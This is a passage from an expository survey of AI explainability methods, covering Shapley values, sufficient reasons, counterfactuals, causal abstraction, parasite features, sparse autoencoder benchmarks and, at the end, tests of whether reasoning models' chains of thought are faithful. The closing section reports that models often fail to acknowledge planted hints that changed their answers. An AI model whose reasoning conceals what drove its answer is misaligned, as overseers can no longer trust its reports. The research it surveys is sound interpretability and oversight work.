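- v({x₁, x₂}) = 1, because it approves this applicant.

There are only two orders in which the features can join:

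| Order | x₁ (high income) adds | x₂ (debts) adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Debts, then income | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3/8 | −1/8 |

The values add up to 1/4, the difference between her output of 1 and the average of 3/4. So an irrelevant feature has a score of −1/8, even though both calculations are correct.

Either explanation could mislead her. If she sees −1/8 for her debts, she may hurry to pay them off before her next application, although the bank would approve her with or without them. If she is told only that her high income was sufficient, she may conclude that the bank ignores debts and borrow more. If she then lost her income, the bank would refuse her because of those debts.

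### When a relevant feature scores zero

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that worse conflicts exist in models with arbitrarily many features. One of its examples has three yes-or-no features. It works like the lender who judges people with a job by their income and pensioners by their savings, except that this lender always approves when the deciding fact is high. If an applicant has a job, a high income and high savings, her approval has two sufficient reasons, income with savings and income with employment status. Employment status is therefore relevant, but its Shapley value is 0.

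The zero results from two effects that cancel out. For someone who knows only that her savings are high, learning that she has a job lowers the chance of approval by 1/4, because the savings no longer count. For someone who knows only that her income is high, learning that she has a job raises the chance by 1/4.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, a later article by the same researchers, goes further with an imaginary college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one for every honours student. For other students it predicts none, unless they study arts, in which case the number depends on whether they come from an urban household. The case to explain is an honours student from an urban household who studies science. Two versions of the model differ only in their predictions for arts students without honours:

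| Feature of the student | Shapley value if those arts students get 4 or 7 activities | Shapley value if they get 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Studies science | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Honours status alone guarantees her prediction, so it is the only relevant feature in both versions, yet in one of them it is the only feature that scores zero. Both versions treat every honours student identically, so the scores differ only because of how the versions treat other students, who have little in common with her.

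To see how common such conflicts are, the article checks every possible function of four yes-or-no features. In more than 99% of them, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score for some input, and in more than 55% an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one. An irrelevant feature has the highest score in only 1.9%, and the extreme pattern from the college example never occurs. These percentages don't give the error rate for real models, because most of the functions look nothing like a model that somebody would train.

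### Are these two answers to two questions?

None of these examples breaks Shapley's axioms. The axiom about players who add nothing applies only to features that never change the average output, but the applicant's debts lower it by 1/4 when they are added before her income. A defender of Shapley values can therefore say that they need not agree with relevance, because they measure how far each feature moved the output from its average, while relevance concerns what would keep or change the output in this case.

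Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate this defence. They reply that an irrelevant feature should have no importance, and support this by proving that the smallest changes that alter a model's output never involve one. This is convincing for an applicant who wants to know what she must keep or change, but less so for an auditor who wants to know whether debts generally count against people, because in the bank example they do.

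The two methods answer different questions. People often want to know what would guarantee a decision, but hardly anyone wants to know how much a feature changes the average prediction, averaged again over every order in which one might learn the features. In the college example, zero correctly answers that second question but is a bad answer to nearly anything a student might ask about her honours status.

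### Corrected scores

The same group of researchers later proposed a repair. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws entirely to the choice of v, the function that assigns a value to each group of features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) points out that a different v produces different scores. Shapley's axioms allow only one way to divide the total value among the features once someone has chosen v, but they don't help with choosing it.

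Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe scores that use a logical test in place of the average output. They set v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and v(S) = 0 if it doesn't. Shapley's formula then gives a feature zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For the three examples, the results are:

| Case | Feature | Usual Shapley value | Corrected score |
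|---|---|---|---|
| High income or no debts | Income | 0.38 | 1 |
| | Debts | −0.13 | 0 |
| Income or savings, depending on employment | Income | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| | Savings | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| | Employment status | 0 | 0.17 |
| College, with 4 or 7 activities | Honours | 0 | 1 |
| | Urban household | 0.08 | 0 |
| | Field of study | −0.50 | 0 |

The corrected scores are clearly better for a reader who wants to know what guaranteed the output. But the applicant with debts now sees a score of 0 for those debts, which could lead her to borrow more, just as the sufficient reason could. The corrected scores are also never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against someone.

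Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading when they disagree with relevance. By this definition the corrected scores can't mislead, whatever readers conclude from them. The researchers measured how similarly the two kinds of scores rank the top features, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers to zero on images of handwritten digits. The choice of v therefore makes a large difference in practice, but only a test with readers could show which ranking gives them more accurate beliefs.

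### Why some attributions are no better than guessing

A loan applicant may care less about what guaranteed the decision than about whether earning slightly more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods that share two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be useless for such questions.

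A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over a baseline, which is a set of inputs chosen for comparison:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if it treats features separately whenever the model does. If the model adds a function of income to a function of debts, the attribution for income must be the same as if income were the only feature.

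Both properties cause trouble, even though they sound desirable. Suppose, for example, that two models score applicants by income alone. An applicant earns 3,000, and the baseline consists of two people, who earn 1,000 and 5,000.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (baseline) | 20 | 40 |
| 2,500 | 45 | 55 |
| 3,000 (the applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| 3,500 | 55 | 45 |
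| 5,000 (baseline) | 40 | 20 |

Both models give the applicant a score of 50 and the baseline an average score of 30. Completeness therefore requires every such method to attribute 50 − 30 = 20 points to her income under both models. But a small pay rise would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B. Adding features that the models ignore doesn't help, because linearity and completeness together require those features to receive zero attribution, and income still has to account for all 20 points.

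Now imagine any rule for turning the attribution into advice. It gets the same number, 20, from both models, so it must give the same advice. A rule that says "earn more" 70% of the time is right 70% of the time for model A and 30% of the time for model B. In general,

success rate on models like A + success rate on models like B ≤ 1

where each rate is the worst that the rule achieves on models of that kind. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit.

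Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they can construct a model that combines any behaviour near the case with any attribution, by adjusting the model's outputs for inputs further away. The attribution alone therefore can't show which of two behaviours a model has near the case, or whether it is sensitive to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem requires that the model could be fairly flexible, as neural networks are, and that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood of interest. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, because attributions then do reveal its behaviour.

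Attribution methods that fail in the worst case may still work well on average, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on ordinary trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether a feature's attribution could predict both whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

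Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that used attributions in this way, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. They show that the Shapley values couldn't establish this conclusion, not that it was wrong.

Their remedy is to define the question and run the model. To find out whether an income of 3,500 would help, the bank can enter 3,500 and look at the score. Broader questions take more runs. Checking whether a model reacts to small changes in any of ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%, even assuming its output can't change abruptly.

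*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which concerns features that carry nearly the same information, as income and postcode did for the bank that refused everyone in certain postcodes. If that bank trained its model again, the new version might rely on income instead and be about as accurate. A ranking that put one feature above the other would then be wrong about one of the versions unless it changed between them. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features tied, which the paper does by averaging attributions over many trained models. The average is helpful to a bank that wants to know which features its data make useful, but an applicant wants to know about the one model that refused her, and a tie between income and postcode would hide which of them that model relied on.

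### Proofs that are too many or too long

Sufficient reasons have an advantage over these attributions because the proof covers every possible input, so the same sufficient reason can't explain both an approved loan and a refused one. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* that some less rigorous methods can produce the same explanation for both, in which case neither applicant learns anything from it.

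But one decision can have a very large number of sufficient reasons. Suppose a model checks twenty yes-or-no conditions and approves anyone who meets at least ten. If an applicant meets all twenty, any ten of them form a sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 sufficient reasons. A program that returns one of these can make its ten conditions look essential, even though the applicant could have failed any one of them and still been approved. A list of all the sufficient reasons would be complete but too long to read.

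Even a single reason with ten conditions is more than most people can keep in mind. Izza and colleagues regard size as the most obvious drawback of sufficient reasons, and study a shorter version that gives up certainty. It is a set of features that gives the output a probability above a chosen level. In the example, if each of the other conditions is equally likely to hold or not, fixing any six gives a 97% chance of approval. That is four fewer conditions, but there are still 38,760 such sets. The 97% also depends on how often other people meet the conditions, so the proof now relies on an assumption about the population.

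For complex models, a proof over all inputs may take too long to compute. In that case, Létoffé and colleagues check the guarantee only on a sample, such as the training data, which greatly weakens it. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, two features always match in the data, and the model uses only the objectionable one, such as race. The acceptable feature would still pass this check as a sufficient reason for every decision. A bank could truthfully report that it had checked this on all its data, and the reader would have no hint that the model used race.

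### What counts as a valid counterfactual

A counterfactual is valid if the changed input really does produce the output the person wants. Since a wildly different input might also do so, programs usually look for the closest one:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = the wanted output

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed one and d a measure of distance. A common choice for d is proximity, the total size of all the changes, Σ |xᵢ − xᵢ′|. Another is sparsity, the number of features that differ. Despite the names, lower values are better for both.

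Adding up changes in income, debts and years requires a common unit. For our first loan applicant, let one unit be 1,000 of income, 500 of debt payments, five years in the job or a change of postcode. These are some of her valid counterfactuals:

| What would have to be different | Points | Sparsity | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A postcode that isn't listed | 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Income of 4,500 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
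| Income of 4,000 and five years in the job | 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Income of 4,000 and no debts | 5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Income of 3,500, no debts and five years in the job | 5 | 3 | 2.1 |

If the bank rules out moving house as unreasonable advice, the income of 4,500 is the best counterfactual by both measures. It is valid and minimal, but it can still mislead her in several ways.

As before, she may blame her income. But someone with the same debts and the same two years in the job who lived outside the listed postcodes would need only 3,000, which is what she earns. Her postcode raises the income she needs by 1,500.

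She may also think that an income of 4,500 is her only option, or at least her easiest one, when she could instead earn 4,000 and stay in her job for three more years. Which option a program recommends depends on the units. If one unit were ten years in the job instead of five, the proximity of the second option would fall from 1.6 to 1.3, and a program minimising proximity would recommend it instead, even though neither the model nor the applicant had changed.

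Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that counterfactuals are useful only under assumptions that people easily overlook. One mistaken assumption is that the distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale. How hard it is for someone to earn 1,000 more, for example, has little to do with how widely incomes vary.

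Another assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Our applicant might find a job that pays 4,000, but her years in the job would restart at zero, and she would reach only four points. Features also matter outside the decision. Clearing her debts might use up the money she needs for rent, and the distance formula does not include that effect.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that the advice works only if the model stays the same. Every counterfactual in the table reaches exactly five points, because a search for the smallest change stops as soon as the decision flips. If the bank raised its threshold to six while she was working towards 4,500, she would be refused again even if she followed the advice exactly.

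### Do better scores mean better ratings?

Metrics for counterfactuals could still be useful if people generally preferred the counterfactuals that score well. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* with 85 valid counterfactuals and 167 participants recruited online. The counterfactuals explained model predictions about whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each participant saw twelve counterfactuals and rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

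The researchers compared the ratings with seven metrics. Besides sparsity and proximity, these measured:

- closeness, the distance to the nearest training examples
- diversity, how unrelated the changed features are to one another
- the oracle score, how strongly the model and a separately trained one agree on the new output
- the trust score, how much nearer the changed input is to its new class than to any other
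- completeness, the share of the SHAP importance of the top five features that belongs to the changed ones

The last of these has little to do with completeness in the impossibility theorems, and it has the same problems as Shapley values. In the example of the honours student, honours status has a Shapley value of zero, yet removing it is the only way to change the prediction. With exact Shapley values, this counterfactual would get the worst possible completeness score, because SHAP assigns no importance to the only feature it changes.

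Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated statistically significantly with the average rating, at 0.31. The correlations for the other six metrics were below 0.1 in size. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity, and they found no clear pattern for heart disease. Some of the variation between topics may be chance, since seven metrics, six kinds of rating and three topics make 126 correlations, of which about six would look significant even if none were real. The strongest correlation, at 0.64, is unlikely to be due to chance.

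Combining the metrics hardly helped. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several prediction methods, and on average every method did worse than guessing the mean rating each time. The best combination explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the example they examine most closely. This is the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals, so regressional Goodhart applies and the true figure is probably lower.

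The study was too small to rule out moderate correlations within a topic. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 and a smaller chance of detecting a weaker one. Liedeker and colleagues reasonably argue that a metric would need a strong correlation to replace human judgement, but a weaker one could still help filter out bad explanations. The metrics might also be better at telling good methods from poor ones, which the study could not test because all its counterfactuals came from a single method.

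A larger study of this kind would still measure only plausibility. None of the five questions tested whether participants had come to believe something false about the model, so even a perfect correlation would not show that high-scoring counterfactuals inform people accurately. The advice to earn 4,500 doesn't mention the applicant's postcode, but it would probably get good ratings because it is short, plausible and easy to understand.

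## Tests of whether a network implements a given algorithm

Attributions, sufficient reasons and counterfactuals describe how a model's output depends on its input. But two networks can compute identical outputs in different ways, so finding out how a network reaches its answers requires examining its internal activity. Causal abstraction formally tests whether a network implements a simpler algorithm by changing matching internal parts of both and checking whether they still behave alike.

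### Swapping one internal value

Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees a task with two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then the second, and answers "yes" if the two results agree.

To test whether a network does the same, a researcher first runs the algorithm on two inputs and copies one intermediate result from the second run into the first. With objects written as 0 or 1, this might look as follows:

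| | First pair | Second pair | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Run 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Run 1 with one result from run 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | No (copied) | No | Yes |

The correct answer after the swap differs from the answers from both ordinary runs, so a network can't get it right by repeating either of them.

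The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network in which the units to swap are easy to find. One unit holds the first object minus the second if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Another does the same for the second minus the first. Both are zero exactly when the first pair matches. They hold 0 and 0 in run 1, and 1 and 0 in run 2. The researcher copies the values from run 2 into run 1, lets the later layers finish, and checks whether the network answers "yes".

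Trained networks are rarely this tidy, because they spread one piece of information over many units that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function φ that describes a layer's activity in new coordinates. If h₁ and h₂ are the layer's activity in the two runs, the swap works like this:

1. Compute φ(h₁) and φ(h₂).
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of φ(h₁) with those of φ(h₂).
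3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and put it into the network in place of h₁.
4. Let the remaining layers compute an output, and compare it with the algorithm's output after the matching swap.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

How strict the test is depends on which maps it allows. The simplest map leaves the units as they are. A rotation turns the axes without stretching the space, a general linear map can also stretch and skew it, and a non-linear map can bend it. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on the two-pair task in which researchers could not find the three-step algorithm by looking at sets of units in a trained network, but found it after a rotation.

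Nobody knows the right map in advance, so researchers usually train one to maximize agreement while keeping the network's weights fixed. They then measure accuracy on swaps held back from training. Training therefore optimizes the map for the score, and a more flexible map offers more ways to raise it.

### A test that no algorithm can fail

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if there are no limits on the map. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

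- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activity.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

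Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map that gives perfect agreement on all swaps of values that real inputs can produce. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third assumptions can fail in some networks, but argue that both seem to hold well enough in practice.

An unlimited map can do this because it can work like a lookup table. A layer's activity identifies the input exactly, so the map can distinguish each combination of swapped values. It can then convert that combination into whatever activity makes the later layers produce the algorithm's answer, which means the map itself performs the computation that the algorithm was supposed to explain.

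The fifth assumption matters for anyone worried about deliberate abuse. The bank in our example could not use the theorem to show that its network ignores postcodes, because an algorithm without postcodes would give some applicants a different answer. But it could show that the network perfectly matches both an algorithm that adds up income and debts first and one that checks the postcode first. An engineer who wanted to remove the postcode penalty would not know which description to believe.

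If wrong algorithms always reach a perfect score, that score is no evidence that the network implements the proposed algorithm. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. If a wrong algorithm reached a perfect score only 10% of the time, seeing one should raise her confidence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. If wrong algorithms always reach it, her confidence should stay at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%.

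### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train one on Pythia, a family of small language models. They used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

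Only the two larger models tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet with a flexible non-linear map, agreement with the algorithm reached 100% in models of every size before any training, when their weights were still random. The largest model began to solve the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every earlier stage too. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

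A random network makes a good control because it has not learned any algorithm. If it scores 100% on the test, the score must come from the map between the network and the algorithm.

The results for the task with two pairs were similar but less extreme. With the most complex map, an untrained network reached over 80% agreement, where guessing would give about 50%. In a trained network, linear maps gave much lower agreement in the third layer than in the earlier ones. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so whether an engineer sees a clue to where the network makes its comparisons depends on the choice of map.

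However, one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every map. It copies the first object and then does everything else in a single step. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small to match it, since the network did seem to store the first object. So the maps researchers can train in practice are still limited enough for the test to reject some algorithms, although a rejection may only mean the map was too weak.

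Linear maps gave better evidence. In the largest Pythia model, agreement under these maps rose during training roughly with the model's ability and was nearly perfect only at the end. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can do part of the task themselves. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, while those who allow more flexible maps have no principled way to limit that flexibility.

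### Parasite features

Some of the same researchers later showed that a linear map can also produce a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with a thought experiment about English grammar. A verb agrees with its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", but not in gender. They imagine copying a language model and adding one unit that holds −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the copy writes the same text as the original.

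An absurd algorithm might use a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. Let g be the value of the extra unit and n the activity along the direction that determines the verb. The verb is "is" when n is below zero and "are" when n is above zero. An alignment map can use the coordinates g and r = n − g. This map is linear, and reversible because n = r + g.

| | g | r | n = r + g | Verb |
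|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | 0 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −2 | −1 | is |
| The man, with g from the woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |

The researcher replaces only the coordinate for gender. Because r stays fixed, converting back also changes n, and the model outputs "are". The test counts this as a success for the absurd algorithm, although nothing in the model uses the extra unit.

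Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a feature that joins a direction that detects a property of the input to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Real models often already have a direction that separates sentences by gender, so no unit has to be added to create such a feature.

They prove that a suitable linear map exists if one direction cleanly separates the two classes of input, another direction that isn't parallel to it steers the output, and

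gap / spread > (reach + threshold) / (2 × separation)

The threshold is how far from the middle activity must be along the steering direction, on either side, to determine the output. Along this direction, the reach is the furthest that normal activity gets from the middle, and the gap is the smallest distance between normal activity and a threshold. Along the detecting direction, each class lies at least a distance called the separation from the middle, and the spread is the largest difference within a class.

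The map must stretch the difference between men and women enough to switch any sentence to the other verb, which explains the right-hand side. It must not stretch the differences between one man and another so much that they also change the verb, which explains the left. In the table, sentences of the same gender don't differ at all, so the condition holds easily. A second theorem covers rotations, but its conditions are stricter because a rotation can't stretch anything.

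### Gender, breakfast and carrying the one

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps that rotate the whole layer and then apply a general linear map to only two coordinates. These maps are barely more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use.

They trained such maps to make the subject's gender control the verb in ordinary language models, without adding any units. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap raised the odds of the verb form that the absurd algorithm would produce about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map raised the odds about 12-fold, so a plain rotation may be enough to find a parasite in that model.

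In another test, Llama 3.1 8B classified the sentiment of short reviews, such as one calling a breakfast impressive and rewarding. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the sentiment depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. Swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the intended answer by 37 on average, even though the test used nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data.

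Nobody would seriously propose these algorithms, so the false matches do little harm. False matches are more worrying for two-digit addition, because results on an established benchmark had suggested that language models might add by carrying a one, as children learn to at school. Adding 27 and 64 to get 91 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If a researcher copies "no carry" from the second sum into the first, a model that adds by carrying should answer 81.

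Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations had failed to find the carry in it. The slightly more flexible map found something that passed the test. Sutter and colleagues then checked whether the model really used it:

- They trained new maps to change the answer by some other amount whenever the carry changed. This worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9.
- They removed the two coordinates from the model's activity. Its accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average.
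- They moved the model's activity to many different points in these two coordinates and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry were clearly apart, but in a direction perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For real agreement between subject and verb, the two directions lined up.

The first check is the most convincing. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to add seven, so if a map can make the carry do that, the map's success with ten is little evidence of how the model adds. The second check is weaker, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the loss was slightly larger than for random coordinates. Sutter and colleagues don't conclude that the model never carries. It might store the carry in a form that no linear map can find.

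A reader who heard only that the carry had passed a causal test would probably believe that the model adds the way people do. That belief may well be false, even though the explanation meets the formal standard of causal abstraction.

### The argument about illusions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues had already described a similar problem, which they called an interpretability illusion, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It involves two directions in the network's activity. One separates the inputs but has no effect on later layers. The other is dormant, meaning that it doesn't separate the inputs in normal use, but pushing activity along it changes the output. Swapping activity along a third direction that lies between these two seems to show that the network uses the feature. They considered such explanations unfaithful because they depend on activity that has no effect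 on the rest of the network.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. A network may really use a feature but store it along a direction that partly overlaps with activity that later layers ignore. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its maps. They still praised the examples for moving the field forward, and Geiger is also an author of the published version of the paper the reply criticises.

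The reply establishes that researchers can't dismiss an explanation merely because it involves ignored activity, but not that a high score is enough. *Parasite Features* accepts the objection and redefines a feature as parasitic when the two directions are causally unrelated. The detecting direction may even affect the model's output elsewhere, as gender does when the model chooses between "he" and "she".

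This definition is better but harder to apply. Sutter and colleagues admit that they define "causally unrelated" only informally. Anyone who knows English can judge whether gender and verbs are causally related, but a researcher testing a claim about how a network adds is still trying to find out whether the two directions are related.

### Limits on the map and new cases

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction more broadly. They accept the theorem from 2025 and are even willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever any map connects the two. They still consider such a map valuable because it gives people control. Someone who has it can set each of the algorithm's intermediate values inside the network, without disturbing the others, and get the output the algorithm would produce.

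They say that not every true claim of this kind explains much. A good explanation should also help people predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child solves the task with two pairs when the objects are shapes and faces. If she uses the three-step algorithm, she should also solve it with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If the explanation fails for arrows, it describes only the cases that people have already tested.

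Geiger and colleagues suggest that an algorithm is more likely to predict a network's new behaviour if the map between the two relies on the network's own way of storing information, and that this partly justifies the preference for linear maps. They cite work in which values that researchers had located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would get unfamiliar versions of a task right. In one example, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the new versions used a different currency. Geiger and colleagues don't claim that linear maps are always right, and expect the appropriate limits on the map to vary between systems and tasks.

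The paper that proves the theorem also provides evidence that testing on new cases matters. When its non-linear maps were tested on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, agreement was low. A lookup table fails in the same way, so testing with new names is an easy and effective way to expose one.

But parasite features can meet both requirements. The map that linked breakfast to sentiment was linear, and it worked on new words. Comparing an algorithm's predictions with the model's outputs when nothing is swapped would expose the breakfast algorithm, since it gets the sentiment of ordinary reviews wrong. This comparison would not help with addition, because every correct method of adding two numbers gives the same sums. The defence therefore makes a high score somewhat more informative, but a researcher would still need checks like the three that Sutter and colleagues ran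 on the carry.

### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for it. Sparse autoencoders search for a network's features without being told what to look for. They approximate a layer's activity x as a sum of a few directions,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where most of the z values are zero for any given input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features. Researchers hope that each direction d will then correspond to a concept the network uses, but they can't check this directly, since nobody has a list of the right concepts.

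They use substitute scores. One is the share of the variation in x that the sum reproduces. Another measures how readable the features are. For this, one language model describes what the texts that activate a feature have in common, and another uses the description to guess which other texts will activate it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the reconstruction score on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data combined 3,200 features, about 20 at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real networks. Four leading autoencoder designs had similar reconstruction scores, each reproducing about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

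They then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions in which they had kept some parts random or nearly so:

| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Random" needs qualifying, because most of the closest matches came from a version whose directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. That leaves room for a good deal of learning. When the researchers completely fixed either the directions or the patterns that activate them, reconstruction fell to about 0.6. The language model was also fully trained, unlike the untrained Pythia models, so even a random direction could reflect some of what the model had learned. Korznikov and colleagues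 present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

Some features of the partly random autoencoders had labels as convincing as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A high readability score means only that the label predicts when the feature is active. It does not establish that the network has a concept of kindness and uses it, as a user who saw this label would naturally assume.

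*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* built a perfect autoencoder out of known features. One common score measures how well deleting features removes a false association from a classifier, such as the assumption that all doctors are men. The perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 500 features at a time, the score's correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

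Another kind of score measures how well a few features detect a concept. It did much better, with correlations of up to 0.87, but it separates good autoencoders from very good ones poorly. On one version of the test, almost every trained autoencoder was over 99% accurate, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The audit also included four slight variants of one design, each trained three times on a real language model. On many scores, a different variant did best in each of the three rounds.

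High scores are also only weakly related to practical use. One use is steering, or changing a model's output by turning a feature up or down. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared readability with success at steering and found a rank correlation of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that the more readable of two autoencoders is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation weakened as more features were active at once, and sometimes became negative.

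Choosing a different tool may also matter more than choosing the best autoencoder. The audit cites studies in which classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than plain logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and in which steering a model with these features worked less well than prompting it.

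## Language models' explanations of themselves and scoring by human approval

Testing a network's internal activity requires access to the network and considerable expertise. A language model can also give an account of its answer in ordinary words, which anyone can read. Researchers score these accounts too, either with formal tests or by asking people how good they seem.

### Traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

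A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model generates before its answer. A summary is a shortened version of the trace, usually written by another model. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries and hide the traces.

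A model generates its answer with the reasoning trace in its context, so the trace can influence the answer. A post-hoc explanation is written too late to do so, although it may still correctly describe what did. Summarizing a trace can introduce further errors. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a trace in which the model recalled a value only tentatively, while the summary presented the value as definite.

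Showing users the full trace doesn't solve this, because traces are long and repetitive. In a small experiment reported in *ReTrace* (2025), people who read raw traces misjudged how the model had divided its effort by a median of 14.6 percentage points. With diagrams of the same traces, the median error was 0.3 points.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. Researchers cannot read this information directly from the network, so they test for it indirectly.

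### Planting a hint

The most common test plants a reason for the answer and checks whether the text mentions it:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say C.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours B.
3. If the answer changes to B, the hint presumably caused the change.
4. A person or another model checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

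The score is the share of changed answers for which the trace acknowledges the hint. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues used this test on two models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended it to 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. These are the earlier results and the two extremes of the later ones:

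| Model | Date of the test | Hint acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 39% |
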